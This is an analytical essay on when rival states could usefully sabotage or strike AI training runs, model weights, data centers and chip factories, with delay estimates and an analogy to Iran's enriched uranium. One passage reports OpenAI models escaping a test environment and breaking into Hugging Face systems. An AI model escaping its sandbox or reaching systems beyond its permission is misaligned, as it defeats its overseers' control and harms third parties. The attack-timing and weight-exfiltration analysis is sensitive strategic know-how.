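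### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the end of pretraining

A rival that wanted to treat the finish as a deadline would have to know which computation to watch. Pretraining used to be the obvious one. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

This changed around September 2024, when developers got much more out of post-training by teaching models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with only $20 million of pretraining and the same spending on post-training. Epoch AI calls this estimate rough because it is based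 on limited data and varies from test to test.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show how this could mislead a rival. GPT-4.5 very likely used more training computation than GPT-5, which OpenAI released six months later, in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at a model called GPT-5. GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI then focused on post-training a smaller model and got a better one. A government that judged danger by the size of the run would have attacked to stop GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

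Epoch AI thought OpenAI made that choice partly because it lacked time to run the extra experiments and gather the extra good training data that post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the new methods, and Astra's 100,000 GPUs suggest that it did. A run's size still matters, but it's a poor guide to which of several runs will produce the most capable model.

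A model can also improve without getting a new name. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in results from April 2026, and a later checkpoint of the same model did so in 6 of 10 in results from May. If the later checkpoint was better, a rival that had measured the earlier one would have underestimated the model within weeks. But ten attempts are too few to be sure. Even if the two checkpoints were equally capable, the later one would do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five.

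A developer can improve a model's results without further training by letting it work on a problem for longer, running several copies in parallel, or connecting it to other software. Infobae describes Astra as handling hard tasks by having one agent (a copy of the model working on its own) propose an approach while others test alternatives and check results. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another example in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that two years earlier, people would have expected long tasks to require models that could take in far more text at once, but letting the model write notes to itself went much further than he thought reasonable. An intelligence service that copied or tested only the model's weights could miss these improvements.

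Even the developer may not know what a model can do until well after the model exists. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person directing each step. After more testing, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did have them, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI therefore had a model that met the threshold for at least three and a half weeks before it established this. If a rival had made that threshold its red line, the announcement would have come too late for the rival to prevent the crossing.

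Training runs also aren't cleanly separate, because one model can help train another. Axios reported that Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training. Epoch AI points out that when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the computation used for the large model should count toward the size of the smaller model's run. A developer can therefore lose interest in a model, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4.5, and still use it to improve later ones. Destroying the run that produces the final model would leave the results of earlier runs intact.

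One run may still produce a model so much better than its predecessors that all earlier work looks like preparation. But the developer would probably recognize this only from tests during or after the run, and a rival would recognize it even later.

### What outsiders learn of a run

OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 are a rare example of how news of a run becomes public. In July the company disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tightened security.

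The public learned of both decisions from OpenAI. Its 18 August statement announced the hold on the large run and mentioned the two-week pause. OpenAI lifted the hold on 28 August but didn't announce this until 1 September, so for four days a very large run was under way while the latest public statement described it as suspended. The two statements also leave unclear whether the run had begun before the hold, since the first calls it "planned" and the second says that OpenAI "restarted" it.

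A satellite probably could not have detected the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued while the large run waited. Chips meant for that run could do some of this work.

Astra's run was also hard to identify from outside. Infobae reports that a rack of 72 GPUs draws about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 GPUs would draw roughly 194 megawatts. That is close to the capacity of the first two buildings at Abilene, which had been in full operation since December 2025. An observer could have known that the site had enough power for such a run, but not when the run began.

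In the Stratechery interview, Brockman volunteered the number of GPUs but would not say whether Astra came from a new round of pretraining, how large it was, or how it was built. Outsiders therefore don't know what kind of training the run involved. A press account of 26 August, quoted in the news log *GPT 6*, said that OpenAI's leaders would not estimate how long the new safeguards would delay Astra's launch. The company released Astra eight days later.

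Even the American government heard about the delay to Astra because OpenAI "voluntarily informed" it, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September OpenAI argued that companies should have to report publicly on their progress toward self-improving AI, and said it would keep publishing such information without a requirement, subject to protecting its security and trade secrets. This openness is useful to rivals while it lasts, but a developer that expected an attack would have good reason to stop disclosing its progress.

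Spies may be much better than satellites and journalists at detecting the start of a run. An engineer at the company would know when a large run started, since it ties up thousands of machines and many colleagues. Spies have less of an advantage when the run is small. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that if dangerous capabilities require large pretraining runs, other states could sabotage these runs fairly easily. If a little post-training on an existing model is enough, states might get no early warning and be unable to prevent the capabilities from being developed.

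Such a run could be small. At Infobae's prices, Epoch AI's illustrative $2 million would buy between 570,000 and 800,000 GPU-hours, which 1,000 GPUs would complete in 24 to 33 days. Those GPUs would draw about 2 MW, or 2 percent of one Abilene building's capacity. With 10,000 GPUs, the run would take about three days. No outside observer could distinguish it from the other work at the site.

But the worry about small, invisible post-training runs fits 2024 better than the largest projects of 2026. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing the computation for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from one hundredth of the pretraining budget, growth at that rate would make the two equal in eight months, though Epoch AI doubted that it could continue for much more than a year. OpenAI described the run it put on hold as its largest reinforcement learning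 run. A project trying to reach the frontier through post-training may therefore need a large cluster as well. A small, invisible run remains a concern when someone starts from a model that is already close to dangerous.

### Training spread over several sites

So far the decisive run has had one location, with a limited exception for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, is quoted in the technical notes *GPT 4.5* as saying that the run needed more computing than any one of the company's clusters could supply, so it used several. He didn't say how far apart they were, and using several clusters on the same campus would make little difference to an attacker.

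The usual way of training a model is difficult to do over long distances. Each group of chips processes a different portion of the data and works out how the weights should change. After every step, all the groups combine their results so that they start the next step with identical weights. This requires very fast connections, and one slow or broken group can hold up the others.

A method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the traffic. Each site gets a full copy of the model and trains it separately for a number of steps, H. Suppose that all sites start with weights θ and that site m has reached θ_m after H steps. The site then sends only the difference, Δ_m = θ − θ_m. With M sites, the average is

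Δ = (1/M) × (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M)

and the system uses this average to update the shared weights before the next round. The sites communicate once every H steps instead of every step.

The reduction is large enough to make ordinary network links usable. A model with 12 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 24 gigabytes. Sending that much takes about 38 seconds at 5 gigabits a second, or 96 seconds at 2 gigabits a second. Waiting that long after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time. If the sites exchange results only occasionally, and keep training while the data travels, they lose very little time.

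In the original method, every site still had to wait for the slowest. The Google researchers also fixed this weakness with Decoupled DiLoCo, which goes ahead once a minimum number of sites have reported, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and leaves out any that have failed. A site that comes back receives the updates it missed and rejoins.

Researchers simulated training on up to 2.4 million chips. If each chip is interrupted once a year on average, a cluster of that size has a failure every 13 seconds. A cluster that trained as one unit, but could continue without its failed parts, spent 40 percent of its time on useful work. Splitting it into 16 independent units raised that to 86 percent. However, the researchers used only thousands of physical chips, and the simulated failures were temporary. The simulation did not include an enemy permanently destroying a whole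 site.

Published demonstrations over real distances are much smaller than a frontier run. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that versions of the method had worked for models with up to 10 billion weights, with up to 500 times less communication. By 2026, Decoupled DiLoCo had trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data center. These results make it plausible that larger models could be trained across distant sites, but they do not show that such training would be as efficient with 100,000 chips.

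The largest developers also still use single sites. OpenAI trained Astra in one place, and Infobae estimates that a run on 400,000 GPUs could fill the whole Abilene complex. Concentrating the chips is presumably still easier when a company can get enough power at one site. A developer that feared an attack might accept some loss of efficiency to spread them out.

The benefit could be considerable. Suppose the 145-day run is divided equally among four distant sites, and its speed is proportional to the number of sites left. On day 100, 45 days of work remain at full speed. If a rival then destroys one site, the other three need 60 days to finish, a delay of 15 days. Losing two sites delays the model by 45 days, and losing three delays it by 135. To stop the run completely, the rival would have to find all four sites and destroy them at about the same time, perhaps in several countries. Splitting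 the run would therefore raise C as well as lower D.

The rival would also find it harder to tell whether a site belonged to the run. Each of the four could be a medium-sized data center with other customers, and because they would exchange data slowly, ordinary connections would be enough. The rival might identify two and wrongly think it had found the whole project.

Spreading the work across sites also makes separate checkpoint backups less important. In the single-site example, the owner suffered the 245-day delay because every copy of the weights was in the building that the rival destroyed. With DiLoCo, each site has to hold a full copy of the model to take part in the training, so as long as one site survives, the owner still has a recent version of the weights, even without a separate backup.

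## When do model weights pass beyond the reach of a physical attack?

A trained model is beyond the reach of a physical attack once a usable copy exists somewhere the attacker can't find or hit. Making that copy takes minutes or hours. Copying the model is harder to reverse than switching on a cluster or finishing a training run, but a rival can rarely tell whether it has happened.

### The size of a trained model

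Mistral Large 4, a model that the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). If each weight takes 16 bits, or two bytes, the whole model takes up 2.1 terabytes and fits on one portable drive. The time needed to send it elsewhere is:

time = size in bytes × 8 / link speed in bits per second

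At 10 gigabits per second this gives 2.1 × 10^12 × 8 / 10^10 = 1,680 seconds, or 28 minutes.

A developer that wants to resume training needs more than the weights. A common method of training keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter: two for the weight itself, two for the latest correction to it, four for a more precise version of the weight, and eight for two running averages of past corrections. For a model of this size, that comes to 16.8 terabytes. The real files may be somewhat smaller, because the developer could leave out the latest correction, which the computers can recompute.

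| Files | Size | Time at 1 gigabit/s | Time at 10 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 0.5 TB | 1 h 10 min | 7 min |
| Weights at 16 bits each | 2.1 TB | 4 h 40 min | 28 min |
| Everything needed to resume training | 16.8 TB | 37 h 20 min | 3 h 44 min |
| The same for a model ten times larger | 168 TB | 15.6 days | 37 h 20 min |

These times assume a link that runs at full speed and carries nothing else. Even so, copying takes a small fraction of the time of a training run that lasts several months. If the owner of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model repeatedly sent the full 16.8 terabytes over the faster link, the newest complete copy elsewhere would be at most about seven and a half hours old. After an attack on day 100, the owner would have to repeat at most that much training.

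### When a copy leaves the site

**Backups** can leave the site earliest, as soon as the first day of a training run. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), Hamza Chaudry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, recommends keeping encrypted backups offline or at another site so that sabotage or an outage can't wipe out a model. His recommendation doesn't show how many developers do this, but they have an ordinary reason to, since a fire could otherwise destroy work that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

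The first backup changes little by itself. A checkpoint from day 3 preserves three days of work, and if the developer makes no more copies, an attack on day 100 still destroys the other 97 days of work. The first copy of the finished weights matters most. Sending those weights elsewhere takes 28 minutes, and in the earlier example, an attack after the run would then cause no delay instead of a delay of 290 days.

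Serving customers usually creates more copies of the weights. A company with users in several regions has reason to load the weights onto computers in each, so that answers arrive faster and service continues if one site fails. A rival can therefore infer from a product launch that the weights were on working computers by that date, but not where those computers are or how long they have held the weights. Because developers often use a model internally first, a copy may have left the training site weeks before the launch.

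Theft creates a copy that even the owner may not know about. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have gone undetected in critical American networks for months or even years. A company that discovers a breach may not disclose it. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone, with no connection to a foreign government.

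**Public release** is the only one of these events that developers routinely announce. Mistral released a preview of Large 4 through its own online service on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It put them on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. From then on, anyone could download the model, and Mistral could not take it back.

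A rival that wanted to stop Mistral from releasing the weights had 23 days' notice, but the last real chance had come before the announcement. Bombing a data center during those 23 days would probably not have helped, because the finished model was already serving customers and Mistral needed only one surviving copy to keep its promise.

Public release also removes one of the main reasons for attacking. A government that fears a rival's monopoly on a powerful model has little reason to stop the rival from giving it away. Release would matter more as a deadline to a government worried about who else would get the model. Chaudry warns that criminals or terrorists who obtained a leading model could adapt it for cybercrime or disinformation without its original safety filters. They could do the same with a published model.

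### What the owner knows and the rival has to guess

Irreversibility is the one of the four tests for an equivalent of fueling that model weights come closest to meeting. An owner can delete a copy but can't prove to a rival that no others exist. Used reactor fuel is easier to account for because its weight and radioactivity make it hard to move unnoticed.

There are two exceptions. If the developer encrypted the backup and kept the only key at the training site, destroying the site makes the backup useless. And a copy preserves only one model, so a rival may still be able to stop the developer from training its successor.

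The step also has an exact date, and the value of attack can fall sharply on that date. Destroying the only copy of the finished model causes a delay of 290 days, or about 9.5 months. If each month of delay is worth 2, q is 0.6 and C is 5, then A is 6.4. Once a copy is safe elsewhere, an attack no longer delays this model, and A falls to −5. The attack would still destroy chips, which this calculation leaves out, but the chance to destroy the model would disappear in less than half an hour.

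It fails on visibility, because no satellite can detect a file transfer and a large data center sends and receives a great deal of data anyway. A rival has to estimate p, the probability that at least one usable copy exists elsewhere. The expected delay from an attack on the finished model is then:

D = (1 − p) × 290 days

If the rival puts p at 50 percent, it can expect 145 days of delay, and A is 0.7. At 90 percent, it can expect 29 days, and A is −3.9. With these numbers, attacking stops being worthwhile once p passes about 56 percent.

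So the change is sudden for the owner but looks gradual to the rival, which doesn't know whether a copy has left the site. Suppose the rival is sure that none has left on the day the run ends, and thinks the owner has a 10 percent chance of making one on each following day. By the eighth day it would put p, the probability that a copy exists elsewhere, at 57 percent and give up on attacking. The owner might have sent the files away within the first hour, or might not have sent them yet. In practice, a rival would probably assume from the start that backups exist, and so would never have seen an opportunity to attack.

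A spy who knew the company's backup arrangements could tell a government that all copies of the weights were still in one building. That would be the most dangerous situation for the company, because the government would have a reason to attack at once and good evidence that an attack would work.

### How well developers guard the weights

If rival states can steal weights easily, the copy that puts a model beyond the reach of a physical attack may be one that a rival has stolen. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) conclude that all the leading American developers are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. Both work at Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI security. Their year-long investigation included interviews with more than 100 specialists, among them special forces operators,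 intelligence professionals and people at leading AI companies.

They report that during an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, company insiders told them state-backed thieves were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because so much of its work was probably being spied on.

The public evidence is weaker than the insiders' claim. Harris and Harris list cases that they think justify the insiders' concerns. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and hackers backed by the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key. These cases show that China is interested and has capable hackers, but none is a documented theft of a frontier model's weights. Outsiders can't check the insiders' claim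 because the insiders are anonymous and Gladstone redacted parts of the report.

OpenAI said the report's claims about its security "appear outdated", according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the Harris brothers also acknowledged that security at the leading companies had improved somewhat over the previous year, though they still thought it completely inadequate against a state. Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS agreed that the defenders were at a disadvantage. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already broken into Nvidia and reached its intellectual property, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable.

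IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, is similarly pessimistic about data centers. It says they are not on track to be secure against the most capable states, and that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers. It also says companies are likely to spend too little on security, because a breach also harms national security and other companies, and the breached company doesn't have to pay for all of that harm.

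But IAPS also finds that the size of the files helps the defender. Nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers the way a researcher can memorize an idea and describe it to someone else, and moving that much data secretly is difficult. If a developer limited all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, transferring the 2.1 terabytes out would take more than 19 days, giving security staff time to notice.

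The Federation's January 2026 report is the most recent of these assessments, though it describes a July 2025 meeting of about 50 people from government, industry and research. They said that many AI developers' security was still closer to a university's or a startup's than to the protection of sensitive national technology. OpenAI has tightened its security since then, and the report can't show how much difference that made. These assessments rely mostly on expert opinion, not systematic tests of each company's defenses. They make successful theft by a major state plausible, and perhaps likely, but don't establish that it has happened to any particular model.

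A developer also has to balance theft against destruction. The traffic limit that slows a thief would slow the developer's own backups on the same connection, and every extra copy is something else to guard. Suppose that each copy has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, and that an attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, they combine as follows:

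| Copies | Chance that someone steals at least one | Chance that an attack destroys all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 26% | 1.6% |

The chances would not really be independent, since one employee might have access to every copy. But a developer that worries mainly about spies will keep few copies in a few well-guarded places, which gives a rival more time to destroy the model, while one that fears an attack will spread copies widely and accept more risk of theft.

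### Does a thief still have a reason to attack?

A rival that has stolen the weights has less reason to destroy the originals, because the owner no longer has a monopoly on the model and the rival can use its own copy to build defenses.

The thief can also test the stolen model to find out whether its fears were justified. In the reactor example, q was 0.6 and A was 9.4. If the tests lower q to 0.1, A falls to −2.6 and the thief no longer has reason to attack. If they raise q to 0.9, A rises to 16.6. Theft therefore makes attack less likely only if the model turns out to be less dangerous than the thief feared, or if having a copy is enough protection against it.

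A stolen copy may protect the thief against the owner's dominance, but not against the other danger Hendrycks and colleagues described, the owner losing control of the model. If the owner is about to connect a dangerous system to the outside world, having a copy does not make the thief safer.

A saboteur might even begin with theft. Harris and Harris describe a scenario that national security professionals told them was a very real possibility. An American company comes close to building superintelligence, and China notices. China steals what it needs to reproduce the work, then sabotages the company in ways it can deny while giving the stolen technology to its own leading companies to finish.

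Stealing the weights before sabotaging their owner would make sense for a state that wanted to win the race. Suppose the state is 12 months behind and can delay the owner by six months. Without the theft, sabotage would only cut the owner's lead to six months. If the stolen files let the state draw level first, the same sabotage would put it six months ahead. This example assumes that the weights save the thief a full year of work, which may be too high an estimate, but it shows how a stolen copy can make delaying the owner more valuable.

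The original owner may also become an attacker. If it discovers the theft, it can't get the copy back by force, but it might threaten the data centers the thief needs to run the model. A third country that has no copy now faces two states that do, and disabling one would leave the other with the model.

### What a surviving copy cannot do

A copy preserves what the model has learned, but somebody still needs chips to run it. Mistral Large 4 needs fairly few. According to news.at, all the examples in Mistral's technical description use eight GPUs. The chips' memory has to hold all 1.05 trillion parameters, but only about 52 billion are active at a time, because each step uses four of the model's 128 specialized sub-networks, plus one that it always uses.

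Suppose a frontier model also runs on groups of eight GPUs, and an attack leaves its owner with 2,000 of its 100,000 GPUs. The owner could run 12,500 copies of the model before the attack and only 250 afterwards. Each copy would do any single task as quickly and as well as before, but together the copies could do only 2 percent as much work.

Training a successor would be far harder, because the 145-day run on 100,000 chips would take almost 20 years on 2,000. The model would survive, but the project to build better ones would stop until the owner found more chips.

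Whether losing 98 percent of the chips would satisfy an attacker depends on what it feared. If one copy of the model could find serious weaknesses in an enemy's military networks, 250 groups of GPUs would be more than enough. If the attacker feared a vast automated workforce, or a model that would quickly design better ones, the loss would matter a great deal. A government that says it wants to "stop the model" therefore has to decide whether it means destroying the existing files or removing the ability to use and improve them, because an attack can achieve only the second once a copy is out of reach.

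The project also includes software, training data and the results of past experiments. The owner can copy these too, but a backup of the weights alone would not contain them. Most of the researchers work away from the data center, so a strike on it would usually leave the owner with people who know how the model was made and what failed along the way. A thief with only the weights would have a finished model but would have to work out much of this knowledge or steal it separately. The owner could therefore continue its project after losing a data center more easily than a thief could start a new project with stolen weights.

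### Iran's missing uranium

Iran's enriched uranium is a closer parallel to model weights than the fueling of its reactor at Bushehr. Outsiders know the uranium existed but haven't been able to check where it is since the strikes of June 2025. The missing material includes 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg at lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, which describes an IAEA report of 13 November 2026. The highly enriched part is up to 60 percent pure, a short step from the 90 percent used in weapons. It could provide material for up to ten bombs, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*.

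The IAEA still had no access to the bombed sites a week after that report. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let inspectors return, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

The IAEA can't verify where the uranium is, but Iran may not have moved it. CSIS thought that Iran had probably dispersed it to secret locations. But Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in April 2026 that most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief* (2026). In June he described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile had stayed where it was before the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Nobody has been able to check either account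 on the ground. Attackers trying to find model weights would similarly have a good idea of where one copy used to be, but only impressions of what happened next.

The strikes also made Iran's nuclear work harder to monitor. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States has since offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. An attack on an AI company might likewise end the announcements and inspections from which outsiders had learned the most about it.

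Iran's case also shows the difference between an asset and a project. Much of the uranium has probably survived, but the June 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants Iran had in service. In October 2026 Grossi said there were no signs that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Iran still has the material but is much less able to use it, somewhat like a developer that has kept its weights and lost most of its chips.

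The attackers didn't give up when the stockpile survived. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and struck nuclear facilities again. President Trump has insisted that the purpose was to prevent an Iranian bomb, although in 2025 he claimed that that year's strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear program. The missing uranium may not have caused the second campaign, since governments can have several reasons for going to war. Still, the campaign suggests that a rival may keep attacking after the most important asset is out of reach, by targeting whatever the owner needs to use it.

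The comparison fails in one important way, because Iran can hide its uranium but can't copy it. Inspectors know how much uranium they are looking for, so if they found all 440.9 kg at Isfahan, they would know that none of that stockpile was anywhere else. If they found a model's weights on a server, they still wouldn't know whether there were other copies elsewhere.

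## How much delay would destroying the hardware still buy?

Destroying most of a country's AI chips would probably delay its leading AI project by a few months to a few years. The delay depends more on how fast the country can replace the chips than on how many it loses. An attack tends to achieve the most when the project is still years from completion, which is when a rival has the least evidence that the project is dangerous.

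### A model of strikes on AI hardware

In the examples so far, the delay D was invented or came from the loss of one cluster. A 2026 model of strikes on American and Chinese AI hardware estimates it for a whole country. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods:

effective compute = computing power × efficiency of methods

If a developer learns to train an equally capable AI model with half as many operations, the effective compute of its chips doubles. The forecasting model uses assumed levels of effective compute at which AI might outperform human AI researchers or become superintelligent. It forecasts when a country will reach those levels without an attack, then repeats the forecast without the hardware that an attack would destroy. The delay is the difference between the two dates.

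The author took Romeo Dean's forecast of the world's computing power and used Epoch AI's data to divide it among countries and sites. China starts with about 14 percent of the total. The author lowered this to 9 percent by the date of the strike, assuming that the United States will partly block China from legally importing, smuggling or remotely using foreign chips.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that more computing power speeds up the search for better methods. It lets a developer run more experiments and, increasingly, run AI systems that design and test experiments themselves. A strike that removes chips therefore also slows that search.

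The author compared three classes of attack. A minimal strike hits either the largest data centers or the factories that supply the chips. A medium strike hits both. In a maximal strike, the attacker also keeps destroying new data centers as they open.

### Why losing 90 percent of the chips matters so little

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing chips barely changes the modeled timeline if construction continues as planned. The country adds more computing power each year than the year before, and each new chip is better than the old ones, so new deliveries soon exceed what was lost.

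A much simpler calculation, separate from the model, shows why. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year and better methods also double what each chip can do every year, so effective compute quadruples annually. Let the country's computing power at the time of the attack be 1. If the attacker destroys 90 percent of it and deliveries continue on schedule, the country has 2^t − 0.9 after t years instead of 2^t.

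If the project was two years from its target, it needed 4 × 4 = 16 times its current effective compute. It now reaches the target when

(2^t − 0.9) × 2^t = 16

which happens after about 2.16 years, a delay of two months. The attacker destroyed 0.9 units of computing power, but the country was going to receive three more units in those two years anyway.

### Chip factories as an early target

Attacking the chip supply delays a project far more, as long as the attack comes early. The largest delay it could cause is nearly ten times the largest from attacking data centers alone. Only a handful of factories make and package the most advanced chips. By one estimate, losing them would remove more than 90 percent of future computing power for years, even if the companies that supply their machines and memory survived.

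The advantage fades as the project nears completion, because the country has already installed most of the chips it needs. In the model, this happens around the time developers first have working systems powerful enough to alarm a rival.

To include this kind of attack in the simple calculation, suppose that chip deliveries stop completely for three years and then resume where they left off, while methods keep improving at the same rate. During the halt, effective compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, so the remaining work takes twice as long. A project one year from its target would need two years. If the project was more than 18 months away, deliveries resume before it finishes, and the delay is 18 months no matter how far away it was.

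| Time left before the target | Delay from destroying 90% of installed chips | Delay from a three-year halt in deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 month | 18 months |
| 2 years | 2 months | 18 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |

In the last few months of a project, bombing its data centers delays it more than stopping the chip factories would, because replacement chips can't arrive in time. The paper likewise concludes that an attacker seeking an emergency delay would have to go back to hitting data centers.

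Combining the two attacks does not increase the maximum delay by much, but the combined attack stays effective later into the project, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on the factories that make new ones.

Attacks that continue month after month have the largest effect. In the maximal strike, the attacker destroys 90 percent of existing computing power and then 90 percent of whatever the country adds each month. Because the factories are also gone, most of the planned chips never exist, and the attacker destroys most of the rest. In the simple calculation, holding a country permanently to a fraction r of its planned computing power causes a delay of

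delay in years = log(1/r) / log(4)

Limiting a developer to half its planned hardware delays it by six months, a tenth by 20 months, and a hundredth by 40 months. Removing the next 9 percent therefore adds as much delay as removing the first 90 percent. The real delay from such extreme losses would be longer, because the formula assumes that methods improve as fast as before, and a developer with almost no chips could run few experiments.

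None of the modeled attacks in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. The author suggests a delay of one to five years as a rough guide for large attacks in general. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which has no numerical model, argues that sabotage would slow AI development for a while but is unlikely to stop it permanently, because some progress does not depend on large clusters in particular places. MIRI, a research institute that favors stopping the development of superintelligence, also doubts in *Refining MAIM* that sabotage can keep a rival from making progress.

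### What happens to the surviving chips

A government whose data centers have just been attacked could take the remaining chips and give them to its leading developer. In the model, this nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike. That result assumes the developer gets nine tenths of the country's surviving computing power, and nine tenths of everything the country builds later, and uses all of it for AI research instead of serving customers.

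For example, in an invented country with 100 units of computing power, the leading developer has 25. Serving customers takes 37 percent of those, the author's starting figure, which leaves almost 16 units for research. An attack then destroys 80 of the country's units. The government gives the developer 18 of the remaining 20, so the developer now has more computing power for research than before the attack. The attacker would have to destroy more than about 82 percent of the country's total to leave the developer worse off.

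This would hurt other users of AI chips, including hospitals, banks and other companies. The calculation also assumes that the surviving chips suit the work and that engineers can combine them quickly. Many would be in distant buildings, and some would be older or designed for running models instead of training them. The author's figure of nine tenths is therefore probably close to the most a government could achieve, and a smaller transfer would leave more of the delay in place.

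Weak attacks can even backfire. If China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, the United States might respond by pooling its chips, and its leading developer could end up with more computing power than it would have had without the blockade. A rival would therefore have to predict the political response as well as the physical damage.

A country that had already pooled its chips would have a smaller reserve. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to centralize its computing power in clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs, so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match the American ones. This would speed up the leading Chinese project in peacetime but make a strike on it more effective, since the government would have fewer chips elsewhere to replace those destroyed.

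### The best time to attack comes before the evidence

A rival that waits for proof before destroying the hardware loses much of the delay it could have caused. Construction is visible early, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that counting chips and data centers is probably not an accurate way to forecast superintelligence. Tests of finished models are better evidence, but they come late.

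The table below uses the formula for the value of attack to show how the two trends combine. It takes the delays from the three-year halt in deliveries and sets h = 1 and C = 5, as in the reactor example. The values of q, the probability that the project is the dangerous one, are invented and rise as evidence accumulates.

| Time left | q | D (months) | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.2 | 18 | −1.4 |
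| 18 months | 0.4 | 18 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 0.7 | 6 | −0.8 |
| 3 months | 0.9 | 3 | −2.3 |

At first the attacker gains by waiting, because it learns more and the delay an attack would cause stays the same. After the 18-month mark, it loses one month of delay for every month it waits. By the time it is 90 percent sure, attacking the factories is no longer worthwhile.

A cost of 5 is almost certainly too low here. Nearly every advanced economy depends on the same few chip factories, so an attack on them would harm countries outside the dispute. It could also harm the attacker. China still relies heavily on imported or smuggled Nvidia chips, so attacking the American supply chain would damage its own. A higher cost would shorten or eliminate the period in which A is positive.

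After the 18-month mark, waiting gradually reduces the delay a government could gain, with no sudden change like the one when a reactor is fueled. A government that misses the mark by a week loses only about a week of delay. The mark is also hard to identify, because an intelligence service that thinks a project is between one and four years from superintelligence can't tell whether it has passed. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that even the arrival of AI with human-level ability at a wide variety of tasks may not be a distinct event or one that others can observe. CNAS wants the American government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing such AI first.

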